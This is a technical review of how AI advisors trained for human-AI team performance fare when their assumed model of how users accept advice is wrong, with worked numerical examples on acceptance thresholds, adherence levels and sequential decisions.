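# AI Advisors Trained for Team Performance When the Model of the User Is Wrong

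## How an advisor is trained for team performance and what it assumes about the user

An AI advisor recommends a decision to a person, who then accepts or rejects the recommendation. Doctors, lenders and courts use such systems. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this arrangement the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside human experts. They also note that the European AI Act requires human oversight in high-stakes applications, so the arrangement may well persist even where the AI alone would do better.

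Developers usually train an advisor as if it would work alone, rewarding it for accuracy. But a hospital or a bank cares about the decision the person finally makes and the hours the person spends on it. Team utility is the value of that final decision minus a penalty for human effort. A team-optimized advisor is one trained to maximize team utility.

To train an advisor for team performance, the developer must predict when people will accept its advice, when they will work the case out for themselves, and how well they will then do. This prediction is called the user model, and it is misspecified if it differs in any way from how real users behave. Researchers are increasingly studying how much of the benefit of team training remains when the user model is misspecified, and whether training for a range of possible users is a good remedy, but both questions are still open.

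### Accept or solve

Much of that literature builds on or disputes a formulation from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020). The advisor is a classifier, h, that outputs a probability for every possible answer to a case x. The user sees the most probable answer, ŷ, and its probability, h(x)[ŷ], which serves as the advisor's stated confidence.

The user can now accept the recommendation as the final decision, or ignore it and solve the problem unaided. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β, where β is at least 1. Solving also carries a penalty of λ for the time or effort it takes, which accepting avoids.

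| | Final decision correct | Final decision wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

One more number completes the set-up: a, the probability that a user who solves the task gets it right.

When should the user accept? Write p for the stated confidence, and suppose that p really is the chance that the recommendation is correct. Accepting is then worth p − (1 − p)β on average, and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. A rational user accepts when the first quantity is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to p ≥ c, where

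c = a − λ/(1 + β)

This c is the acceptance threshold, the lowest stated confidence at which the user accepts without solving. For a user who never errs (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. If the user is right only 80% of the time, the threshold drops to 0.55. If the user never errs but the penalty for a mistake is five times as large (β = 5), it rises to about 0.92.

Bansal and colleagues then write down the team utility of a single case whose true answer is y:

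ψ(x, y) = (1 + β)·h(x)[y] − β, if h(x)[ŷ] ≥ c

ψ(x, y) = (1 + β)·a − β − λ, otherwise

The training loss is −ψ. The condition on the first line uses the advisor's confidence in its own recommendation, while the value uses the probability it gave to the true answer. These differ when the advisor is confidently wrong. With β = 1, an advisor that gives probability 0.9 to the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question scores −0.8, whereas a perfect user solving the task at λ = 0.5 would have scored 0.5.

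Log-loss, the standard loss for training classifiers, rewards every increase in the probability of the right answer on every case, whereas the second line of ψ does not depend on h. An advisor that goes from 55% to 70% sure of a correct answer lowers its log-loss, but a user with a threshold of 0.75 ignores it either way.

A less accurate advisor can therefore make a better teammate. Suppose one advisor is 95% sure on 50 cases out of 100 and 70% sure on the other 50, and is right exactly that often. Its accuracy is 82.5%. A second advisor is equally well calibrated but is 95% sure on 70 cases and 50% sure on the other 30, so its accuracy is 81.5%. By the payoff table, each case the perfect user above accepts at 95% is worth 0.9 on average, and each case the user solves is worth 0.5. The first team therefore averages 0.70 and the second 0.78. The second advisor is less accurate only on cases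 the user solves without its advice, so those errors don't lower the team's score.

The flat stretch of ψ also makes training hard to start. A freshly initialized classifier is unsure about nearly everything, so almost all cases fall below the threshold, where the gradient is zero, and training makes no progress. Bansal and colleagues therefore started with a classifier they had already trained for accuracy.

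### What the threshold takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the user is equally accurate on every case, so a single a covers both easy and hard scans. It also assumes that the developer knows λ and β, that the user always works out which option has the higher expected value and picks it, and that the user takes the advisor's stated confidence at face value.

That last assumption makes sense only if the advisor is calibrated, meaning that it is right on 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence, and likewise at other levels. Above the threshold, ψ rewards overstated confidence because it is linear in the stated probability, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as an incentive for calibrated beliefs. Take a case where "yes" has a true probability of 0.8, with β = 1 and the threshold at 0.75. An advisor that states 0.8 scores 0.6 if the answer is yes and −0.6 if it is no,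 for an average of 0.36. An advisor that states 1.0 averages 0.6. Log-loss, by contrast, is lowest on average when the stated probability equals the true one. The exaggeration does not harm the assumed user, for whom accepting an 80% recommendation is the right choice at a threshold of 0.75. A more cautious user with a threshold of 0.9 would want to solve that case themselves, but cannot tell from a stated confidence of 1.0 that they should.

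The same linearity explains why Bansal and colleagues distinguish between two scores. Expected utility is ψ. Empirical utility is the reward taken directly from the payoff table, so a correct recommendation accepted at 80% confidence earns the full 1 instead of 0.6. In principle, an advisor can improve on one score and get worse on the other.

Even perfect calibration may not be enough once the user has an opinion about the case. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, for a broad class of utility functions, there are data distributions on which a rational user can never decide optimally from calibrated confidence. An advisor may be calibrated over all cases but badly miscalibrated on those where the user feels unsure. Calibrating the advisor within each level of the user's own confidence is sufficient to fix this. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance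 under Human-Alignment* (2026) shows theoretically that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the best decision policy is easier to learn when the advisor's confidence aligns perfectly with the user's.

Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that their model of the user is simple and suggested several ways to relax its assumptions. When confidence clears the threshold, a user might accept the advice with some probability below 1, estimated from past behavior. This covers people who refuse good advice but not those who accept advice below the threshold, which is at least as worrying. A user might also rely on features of the situation instead of stated confidence. Their example is a Tesla driver who learns to override the Autopilot according to the road, the sun glare and the weather. The developer can then use a loss that stays constant wherever the driver would take over and follows the advisor's performance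 everywhere else.

They left other complications for future work: users may combine the advice with their own evidence, differ from one another, and change as they learn. They also warned that optimizing for the team can still lead to serious mistakes if the developer underestimates the costs.

### Other ways to model the user

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) have the person answer before seeing the advice. The person places a pointer on a scale between two answers, then sees the advice marked on the same scale and may move the pointer. Their user model has two stages. The activation stage gives the probability that the person moves the pointer, and the integration stage predicts how far it moves if it does. Each stage is a small neural network that takes as input the person's initial response, the advice, and characteristics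 such as age and sex. They fit the activation network to every response and the integration network only to responses that changed. They use the fitted model to adjust the confidence that the advisor displays. Unlike the accept-or-solve user, this user can move part of the way towards the advice.

A different approach is to learn from data whether a person will give in. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, object that Bansal and colleagues credit the user with optimal judgment about when to accept. They replace the threshold with an estimated probability that this individual accepts a recommendation that contradicts their own first answer. In the fuller treatment by Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, the probability, call it q, depends on the person's confidence and on the advisor's. The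 expected loss from one contradicting recommendation is

q × (loss if the advisor's answer stands) + (1 − q) × (loss if the person's answer stands) + α

where α is the cost of reconciling the disagreement. The cost sits in a different place here. For Bansal and colleagues the advisor saves effort, because a user who accepts need not solve. Here the person has already done the work, and a contradiction only adds to it. It follows that this advisor should sometimes keep quiet, and the method lets it withhold advice whenever speaking up would raise the expected loss.

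The third model is much cruder. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study decisions made in sequence, where each choice affects the situation that comes next, as when a doctor adjusts a treatment over weeks. They call what the person would do without the advisor the baseline policy. A single number θ between 0 and 1, the adherence level, gives the probability that the person follows the recommendation instead:

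effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

At θ = 1 the person always follows the advice, and at θ = 0 the advice has no effect. The model does not include the reasons people deviate. The researchers consider this an advantage because an algorithm usually cannot observe those reasons.

### Where a user model can go wrong

The simplest mistake in a user model is to get the overall level of acceptance wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. (When they agree, nobody can tell who followed whom.) Over-acceptance means this level is higher than the user model predicts, and under-acceptance means it is lower. For example, a doctor may plan a treatment as though the patient will take every tablet, but long-term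 adherence to therapy for chronic illness is as low as 50%, according to the World Health Organization (cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet).

Over-acceptance in this sense differs from what Guo and colleagues call over-reliance, which they measure against a perfectly rational decision-maker. If a developer plans for stubborn users and gets sensible ones, the result is over-acceptance, even though the users are doing nothing wrong.

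A developer can also correctly estimate how often a user accepts advice but be wrong about which advice the user accepts. Suppose a user and an advisor disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the advisor is right on 50. A user who accepts exactly those 50 recommendations answers all 100 questions correctly, while one who accepts 50 at random gets about 50 right, even though both rely on the advisor equally often. Guo and colleagues call the second user's shortfall discrimination loss. Berger and colleagues likewise distinguish a person's general readiness to take advice from the ability to tell good advice from bad.

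People may decide whether to follow advice based on something the user model leaves out. A driver follows the satnav closely in a strange city but ignores it two streets from home, however high its confidence in the route. Mahmood, Lu and Yin model users this way in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*. In their model, people accept advice when their confidence in their own judgment is below some threshold, regardless of the advisor's confidence. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider adherence that varies with the situation or the advice. For example, doctors may be more likely to disregard an algorithm when the patient is in critical condition, and more likely to follow it when the suggested dose is close to the one they already had in mind.

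The model of the user can also be wrong about the user's skill, a, or the effort of checking, λ. Someone filling in a tax return can verify a suggested deduction in a minute if the receipts are on the desk, but needs an evening if they are in the attic. The same person may be reliable on salary and unreliable on foreign dividends, so no single value of a describes both. In the threshold formula, overstating a by 0.1 raises the predicted threshold by 0.1, while overstating λ by 0.1 lowers it by 0.05 when β = 1 and by less than 0.02 when β = 5. Errors about skill therefore shift the predicted threshold more than equal errors about the effort of checking, especially when the stakes are high.

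Bansal and colleagues use the single number a both for how good users think they are, which affects whether they accept or solve, and for how good they really are, which affects the payoff. Mahmood and colleagues remark that people often overestimate or underestimate their abilities, so a realistic model would need two numbers.

Users also differ from each other, so a model of the average user may not describe any of them. If half the users accept all advice and half accept none, a user model with 50% acceptance has the right mean but is wrong about every user. In interviews about everyday chatbot use for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said that they always verify what a language model tells them, 51% that they check selectively, and 11% that they do not check at all. Those who checked selectively often decided based on the stakes, such as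 whether they were writing a university essay, so the figures reflect differences between cases as well as between people. Mahmood and colleagues account for differences between users by drawing the self-confidence threshold from a distribution, which the developer must still know or guess. Wolczynski and colleagues fit a separate acceptance model to each person, which requires collecting data from each person.

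The advisor itself causes the last kind of error. After a weather app wrongly forecasts rain on three Saturdays, its owner stops carrying an umbrella. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes advised decisions as a repeating cycle of input, suggestion, decision and reward, in which the person gradually learns when to trust the AI. People may also form beliefs about the AI's intentions, and *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) argues that designers should model those beliefs as well as behavior.

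Users may not reach the right level of trust in a machine by learning from experience. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on a doctor who finds out whether the machine was right only after choosing to act, for instance by taking a biopsy. Even a rational doctor can fail to learn how good the machine is and keep sometimes overruling it forever.

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) model how an advisor's recommendations affect users' willingness to follow it. They assume that users keep their own answer whenever they feel confident. On the remaining cases, users follow the advisor with a probability equal to the share of confident cases on which it agrees with them. If an advisor contradicts users on 30% of their confident cases, they follow it with a probability of only 70% on the others, even if it was right every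 time it contradicted them.

Measuring behavior before training an advisor may not prevent misspecification, because people may respond differently to the new advisor. Wolczynski and colleagues collect data on acceptance while people work with a general-purpose advisor, then use the data to train a new advisor that gives different advice. Their acceptance model takes the advisor's confidence as an input, so it can account for some of the change, but not for a loss of trust caused by the new advice itself. They suggest monitoring performance and retraining when it degrades, though each retraining changes the advice again.

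## What a wrong user model costs in a single decision

A wrong user model does harm when it leads the developer to pick an advisor that works worse with real users than another would have. Whether that happens depends on how the users differ from the model. A small example shows most of the possibilities.

### Two advisors

Let λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a = 1, which puts the acceptance threshold at 0.75. By the payoff table, a case the user solves is worth 0.5, and accepting a recommendation that has probability r of being right is worth 2r − 1 on average. The cases fall into two equally sized groups. Advisor 1 is 74% accurate on both. Advisor 2 is 90% accurate on one and 50% accurate on the other, or 70% overall. Both advisors are calibrated, so their stated confidence in each group equals their accuracy on it.

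The assumed user never accepts advisor 1's recommendations, because the advisor's confidence is always just too low, and gets 0.50 by solving everything. With advisor 2, the same user accepts half the recommendations, which earn 0.8 each, and solves the other half, for an average of 0.65, so the developer picks advisor 2.

Now suppose real users also accept a share q of the low-confidence advice, which the developer expected nobody to rely on. With advisor 1 this hardly matters, because accepting advice that is right 74% of the time is worth 0.48 and solving the task themselves is worth 0.50. The average is 0.50 − 0.02q. With advisor 2 the low-confidence advice is right only half the time, so accepting it is worth 0. Each acceptance loses 0.50, and the average is 0.65 − 0.25q. Advisor 1 is the better choice when q is above about 0.65.

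Under-acceptance does less harm here. If users accept high-confidence advice only with probability p, advisor 2 yields 0.50 + 0.15p, which never falls below the 0.50 from advisor 1. Bansal and colleagues suggested this relaxation, but in this example it can't change the choice of advisor.

Under-acceptance is not always safe. Suppose an advisor 3 is 95% accurate on a quarter of the cases and 50% accurate on the rest. The assumed user gets 0.60 from advisor 3, less than from advisor 2. A cautious user with a threshold of 0.92 also gets 0.60 from advisor 3, but only 0.50 from advisor 2, because this user rejects everything advisor 2 recommends.

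Errors about skill can also reverse the ranking of the two advisors. A user who is right 80% of the time, and knows it, has a threshold of 0.55. This user accepts all of advisor 1's recommendations, which yields 0.48. Solving now yields only 0.1, so advisor 2 yields 0.45. If the same user wrongly believes they never err, they keep the threshold of 0.75 and solve every case themselves when working with advisor 1, which yields an average of 0.10.

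| Real user | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As assumed | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Accepts all advice | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Accepts half of the high-confidence advice and nothing else | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Right 80% of the time and knows it | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Right 80% of the time but believes they never err | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Giving advisor 2 to someone who accepts everything loses 0.08, while giving advisor 1 to the assumed user loses 0.15 and giving it to the overconfident user loses 0.35. Objectives that protect against a range of users have to trade off such losses against each other.

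### When the level of acceptance does not matter

The value of an advisor can be written as the value of solving every case unaided, plus a gain:

gain = average over cases of (probability of acceptance) × (value of accepting − value of solving)

Suppose the user accepts advice at a constant rate s, whatever the advice or the case. Each advisor's gain is then s times a quantity that doesn't depend on s, so changing s scales the differences between advisors without changing their ranking. A developer who assumes 30% acceptance when the true rate is 90% still picks the right advisor.

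If a user accepts all advice at the same rate, the gain depends on the advisor only through its overall accuracy, so the most accurate advisor is best and ordinary accuracy training is the right method. In the example, a user who accepts 30% of all advice at random gets 0.494 from advisor 1 and 0.47 from advisor 2. Team training has an advantage only because people are more likely to accept some recommendations than others.

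The order of the advisors also stays the same if real acceptance is a constant fraction of predicted acceptance, which is why p did not affect the order above. The fraction was not constant for the cautious user, who refused all 90% advice but still took 95% advice.

Real people do not accept advice at a constant rate. Earlier work with real users, which Wolczynski and colleagues build on, found that people accept advice more often the higher the AI's confidence is relative to their own. The result also assumes that a person who rejects the advice does the same thing whatever the advice was.

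Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, drop that assumption. Their case study is a simulated driver-assistance system that recommends one of five accelerations. The best outcome comes from a gentle 0.5 m/s², if the driver carries it out. But how the synthetic drivers deviate depends on the recommendation. Those who ignore "accelerate gently" mostly brake hard, whereas those who ignore "hold your speed" mostly accelerate. When 80% comply, recommending gentle acceleration is narrowly best, with an expected loss of 0.894 against 0.897. When 45% comply, holding speed becomes the better recommendation, with an expected loss of about 0.92 against 1.02 for gentle acceleration, as implied by their figures.

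The paper also derives a rule that excludes some recommendations regardless of what people do when they deviate from the advice. Let κ be a known upper limit on how often people deviate, D the difference in loss between the worst and best actions, and Δ the difference in loss between a given action and the best one. Recommending the given action can be optimal only if (1 − κ)Δ ≤ κD. In the driving example, a limit of 10% leaves only gentle acceleration, a limit of 20% leaves three candidates, and a limit of 55% excludes nothing.

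### A bound on the loss

When acceptance does depend on the advice, we can still bound the error in an advisor's predicted value. Let V(A) be the true value of advisor A, and W(A) the value the developer's model predicts. Suppose that, for every candidate advisor, predicted and real acceptance probabilities differ by at most ε on average over cases, and that the values of accepting and solving differ by at most B in any single case. Acceptance affects an advisor's value only through the gain formula, so V(A) and W(A) differ by at most Bε.

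The developer chooses the advisor with the highest W. Compared with the truly best advisor, the loss is

V(best) − V(chosen) = [V(best) − W(best)] + [W(best) − W(chosen)] + [W(chosen) − V(chosen)]

Each outer bracket is at most Bε. The middle one is at most zero because the chosen advisor has the highest predicted value, so the loss is at most 2Bε.

In the two-advisor example, solving gives 0.5 and accepting gives 1 or −1, so B = 1.5 and the bound is 3ε. An average error of five percentage points can therefore cause a loss of at most 0.15. By the same reasoning, the ranking of two advisors can't reverse unless 2Bε exceeds the predicted gap between them.

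This guarantee is loose. All of advisor 1's advice is low-confidence, so if a user accepts a share q of such advice, ε equals q. The bound rules out a reversal only up to q = 0.05, but the reversal actually happens at q = 0.65. One reason is that B counts every unexpected acceptance as an acceptance of wrong advice, when accepting at 74% lowers the value by only 0.02 on average. Another is that the bound allows for errors that raise one advisor's value and lower the other's, while over-acceptance lowers both. Users would come near the bound only if they accepted the chosen advisor's wrong advice but caught the mistakes of the advisor the developer rejected.

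The proof pattern is standard in statistics. *Contextual Decision Making* (2026) uses it for decisions based on samples from a learned simulator, and separates the loss into a sampling error and a model error. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The model error comes from the difference between the simulator and reality, so drawing more samples does not reduce it. A developer who tests an advisor on a million simulated users still has this model error if the simulation is wrong.

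The closest published result to the 2Bε bound concerns a different kind of help. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025), the algorithm chooses which test results a doctor sees, and the doctor then weighs them according to possibly mistaken beliefs. A test is valuable if it is informative and the doctor roughly understands it. When the algorithm's model of the doctor's beliefs is wrong, the loss is at most the amount by which it may have undervalued the tests it wrongly left out, plus the amount by which it may have overvalued those it wrongly included. If the true differences in value between tests are larger than these margins, the error causes no loss.

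Noti and colleagues point out that losses come in steps because only the ranking of the tests matters. In their example, test 1 has a true weight of 0.3 but the doctor gives it 0.8, while the doctor correctly gives the less informative test 2 a weight of 0.2. If the doctor can run only one test, it should be test 2, which gives a squared error of 0.10. The algorithm still chooses test 2 if it underestimates the doctor's 0.8, as long as its estimate stays above about 0.52. Below that, it switches to test 1 and the error jumps to 0.30.

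### Advice nobody has received yet

The 2Bε bound requires its condition to hold for every candidate advisor, but acceptance measured with the current advisor may not carry over to the others.

Deploying the chosen advisor makes its true value measurable, so the last bracket in the derivation is no longer a guess. The first bracket remains unknown because it concerns the advisor that would have been best, which nobody has deployed. Searching for the highest predicted value also makes the problem worse, since it favors advisors whose value the model happens to overstate.

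In the trust model of Amin and colleagues, how often users accept advice depends on how often the advisor agrees with them on cases where they are confident. Suppose users are right on 90% of their confident yes-or-no cases and the advisor's errors there are independent of theirs. An advisor that is 80% accurate on those cases agrees with users 74% of the time, so they follow it on 74% of their other cases. If the advisor's accuracy rises to 90%, both figures rise to 82%. A developer who correctly measured 74% acceptance with the old advisor and assumed the same rate for the new one would be off by eight percentage points.

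Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by learning about each recommendation from records of how people responded to that same recommendation. They prove that the loss from their algorithm's final advice approaches zero as the algorithm queries more records, provided that the records reflect how people really respond. In the driving simulation, it draws 6,000 responses from logs that cover all five accelerations. This is reasonable for five recommendations in one fixed traffic situation. But an advisor trained on medical records can give different advice from its predecessor for any of thousands of patients, and there will be no log of how doctors responded to the new advice.

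### Bounds for human-AI teams

Recent theory on human-AI teams mostly studies people who blend the advice with their own evidence instead of accepting or rejecting it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove an exact identity for squared error and similar losses (this is a different Amin):

realized benefit of the AI = value of its information if used perfectly − penalty for how the person actually uses it

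With squared error, the penalty is the average squared distance between the person's answer and the best answer given everything both parties know. If perfect use of the AI would cut the error from 0.20 to 0.15, but the person's answer is typically 0.3 away from the best one, the penalty is 0.09 and the AI increases the error by 0.04. The potential gain and the penalty aren't independent, because an advisor with more to offer may also be easier to misuse. A developer who assumes a rational user leaves out the penalty, and can't assume it is the same for all candidate advisors.

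*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calculates team accuracy when a person and an AI share some evidence and the person counts the shared part twice. If the person otherwise gives the AI full weight and already holds more than half of its evidence, making a weak AI somewhat better can lower the team's accuracy. By the paper's formula, someone who is right 76.0% of the time alone drops to 75.8% with an AI that is right 69% of the time and shares 80% of its evidence with them. If they give the AI half the weight, they rise to 76.3%. Distrust can therefore partly cancel double-counting, and a developer who corrects only one of the two errors may do harm, although the effects in this example are small.

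They also apply the model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. People gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight a rational person would, but its help still raised their accuracy by 21 points. In a simulation, correcting the weight added about 2.6 points for GPT-4o and almost nothing for Llama. A large error in trust may therefore lower accuracy only slightly, by an amount that depends on the advisor.

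Other bounds leave out the user's behavior. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) finds that no rule for combining a person's and an AI's answers and confidence levels can beat the better of the two alone once their errors are too strongly correlated. A developer can use this limit to identify a team that has no room to improve, but not to calculate how much they will lose if the user combines the answers differently than they expected when choosing the advisor.

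### Lessons from reward inference

The most developed theory of wrong human models comes from reward inference, where a program infers what a person wants from what they do. The program needs an assumption about how people act on their goals. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means that the better an action is for a person, the more likely they are to take it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. The discouraging theorem applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible human whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model and whose most likely actions are exactly the observed ones, but whose goals the program infers with a squared error more than half the maximum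 possible. The proof changes the person's behavior only in tiny intervals around the observed actions, which barely alters the behavior as a whole but completely changes what the observations imply about the person's goals.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely. Their encouraging theorem assumes that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly, this means that one set of reward parameters explains the behavior best, and small changes in behavior can't move that estimate far. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the model and the real behavior. They show that this divergence grows at most in proportion to the person's error about how the world works, or to the error in the assumed discount rate (how much the person values later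 rewards).

The curvature condition can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Still, in their simulations of gridworlds and a lunar-landing game, better human models consistently led to better inferences. The same held with data from ten human players. In that test, they moved the assumed model step by step towards a policy fitted to the players' own behavior. Real improvements in modeling will probably be less smooth.

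*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues against measuring the error by the distance between reward parameters, because a tiny reward function and its negative are close together by this measure but rank all behavior in opposite ways. The paper instead uses a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all behavior identically, and its results are much more pessimistic. If the assumed discount rate or the model of how actions lead to outcomes is even slightly wrong, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

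These results are compatible with the encouraging theorem because Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all reward functions, while Hong and colleagues assume a unique answer and a well-behaved family of models. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the trouble. They also note that it is harmless to misjudge how noisy a noisily rational person is. Like the constant s above, this error leaves the ranking intact.

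More data may not help either. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers human feedback that is misleading in some fraction of situations. With a limited number of queries, a learner can't reliably tell apart two worlds that differ only in those situations. The resulting loss depends on how common those situations are, how biased the feedback is in them, and how much the two worlds differ.

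The type of error in a user model seems to matter more than the size of the error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found in simulations that inference suffered greatly when the model assumed noisy rationality for a person who had some other bias. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better.

Choosing an advisor tolerates errors in the user model better than inferring a reward does, as long as the developer knows the payoffs. An error about acceptance then causes a loss of at most B per case, and no curvature condition is needed. This protection disappears if the developer infers the payoffs from users' behavior. Someone who accepts at a threshold of 0.75 looks like a rational user for whom solving is worth 0.5. The overconfident user from the table behaves identically, but is right only 80% of the time when solving, which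 makes solving worth 0.1. Suppose one advisor is 80% accurate on every case, and another is 95% accurate on 40% of cases and 50% accurate on the rest. The developer expects a payoff of 0.60 from the first and 0.66 from the second, and picks the second. The overconfident user would get 0.60 from the first but only 0.42 from the second, so the developer loses 0.18 despite having predicted every acceptance correctly.

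## What a wrong adherence level costs when advice is given over many steps

If a user accepts advice at a constant rate, that rate does not change which advisor is best for a single decision, but it can when each decision affects the next. Advice that works well if a doctor follows all of it can be worse than no advice if the doctor follows only half.

### The adherence-aware model

The standard description of such problems is the Markov decision process. At every step the system is in some state, such as a patient's condition. The decision-maker picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy assigns an action to each state. Its return is the average total reward, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 gives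 distant rewards almost full weight.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who, at each step, follows the recommendation with probability θ and the baseline policy otherwise. If the developer knows θ and the baseline policy, finding the best recommendation is no harder than solving an ordinary Markov decision process. The developer replaces the consequences of each action with a mixture that gives weight θ to that action's consequences and 1 − θ to those of the baseline action, then solves the new problem by the usual methods.

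Advice computed this way never does worse than the baseline, because the developer can always recommend the baseline. Its return also never falls as θ rises, because the developer can treat a compliant person like a less compliant one by sometimes recommending what that person would do anyway. Both guarantees require the advice to be computed with the correct θ, but most recommendation algorithms assume that θ is 1.

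### Half-followed advice

A five-state example from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet shows what can go wrong. The decision-maker could be a doctor who starts in state 1 and chooses between a new treatment (state 2) and the usual one (state 3). From either of these, the next choice leads permanently to state 4, which gives a reward of 1 at every step, or to state 5, which gives none. The new treatment also gives an extra reward of 0.1. Without advice, the doctor picks the usual treatment and then correctly moves to state 4. The same doctor would mishandle the new treatment and end up in state 5, but never prescribes it.

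With γ = 0.5, the doctor's own practice returns 0.50. An algorithm that assumes full adherence recommends the new treatment followed by state 4, which would return 0.55. But a doctor who follows half of the recommendations may start the new treatment on advice and then revert to habit at the point where that habit is bad. In the published example, this lowers the return to 0.275, and the return stays below the 0.50 from the doctor's own practice for every adherence level θ between 0 and 0.95.

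Part of this loss is avoidable. The recommended policy in the example also sends patients on the usual treatment to state 5, which doesn't reduce the return under full adherence because no patient is ever on the usual treatment. A standard solution method finds the best action in every state and would recommend state 4 for these patients. With this correction, half-followed advice returns 0.40, but the advice is still worse than no advice for every θ below 0.9.

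The loss can be arbitrarily large. The bonus for trying the new treatment is fixed, but the harm of landing in state 5 lasts forever, so its total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the baseline returns 98.0, while the corrected advice at half adherence returns 73.6. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet let γ approach 1 to prove that, for any θ strictly between 0 and 1 and any amount of loss, there is a decision process in which advice designed for full adherence falls short of the baseline by at least that amount. But the baseline's return grows too, and in this family of examples the loss never exceeds half of that return, or a quarter with the correction. A heavy penalty in state 5 would remove that limit.

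Partial adherence can also help. If the reward in state 5 is 2 instead of 0, the published recommendation returns 0.775 at half adherence, more than the doctor alone (0.50) or the algorithm alone (0.55), because each corrects a mistake in the other's policy. This can happen only if both policies are flawed, since no mixture can beat an optimal policy.

All of these results assume that the doctor decides at every step whether to follow the advice. If the doctor instead decides once per patient, the average return is θ times the algorithm's return plus 1 − θ times the baseline's, which is 0.525 at half adherence, and the ordinary optimum is the best advice whatever θ is. A log showing that doctors followed 50% of recommendations fits both cases, but the same advice gains 0.025 if they decide once per patient and loses 0.10 if they decide at every step (or 0.225 without the correction). A developer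 therefore needs to know both how often doctors follow the advice and whether their adherence clusters by patient.

### When errors in θ matter

As the adherence level θ varies, the best recommendation stays the same over whole intervals and switches at a finite number of points. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove this using the fact that only finitely many policies assign one definite action to each state, and one of them is always optimal. Each such policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in θ. Any two of these curves either coincide or cross finitely many times, so the optimal policy can switch only finitely many times.

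In the corrected example with γ = 0.5, the best recommendation changes from the usual treatment to the new one as θ rises past 0.9. If the true θ is 0.5, any estimate below 0.9 causes no loss, and any estimate above it causes a loss of 0.10. If the true θ is 0.88 and the estimate is 0.92, the developer recommends the wrong treatment but loses less than 0.01, because the two recommendations are equally good at θ = 0.9 and nearly equal close to it.

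A small error in θ greatly reduces returns only where they change steeply with θ. At γ = 0.99, the θ above which ordinary advice is best rises to about 0.999. Mistaking a θ of 0.95 for full adherence then lowers the return by about 4.6 out of 98. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that ordinary advice is always best once θ is close enough to 1, but that can mean following 999 recommendations out of 1,000.

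A person who rarely follows advice will almost never follow two recommendations in a row. The best recommendation is then an action that helps even if the person takes it once and goes back to old habits. The new treatment in the example would not help in that case.

### Losses in simulated problems

To measure the losses in less contrived problems, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compare advice that assumes full adherence with advice designed for the true θ, using γ = 0.99 throughout.

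The first problem is when to repair a machine. The machine wears through eight conditions, the last of which is broken, and two more states represent a normal and a long repair. A working machine earns 20 per step, one in normal repair 18, one in long repair 10, and a broken one nothing. If the user always follows the advice, the best policy is to wait in the first four conditions and repair from the fifth onwards.

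The second problem is choosing a drug dose for a patient who has five possible levels of health and may die. Each step the patient is alive earns a reward of 20 on a low dose, 15 on a medium dose and 10 on a high dose. Higher doses earn less because they are more invasive, but they lower the risk of getting worse. Under full adherence, the best policy gives a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three.

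| Problem | Baseline | Where ordinary advice is best | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | Always wait | θ of 0.88 or more | 13.34% |
| Machine | Repair only after a breakdown | Loses about 0.5% at θ of 0.35 or more | 4.01% |
| Drug dose | Always low | θ of 0.82 or more | 6.52% |
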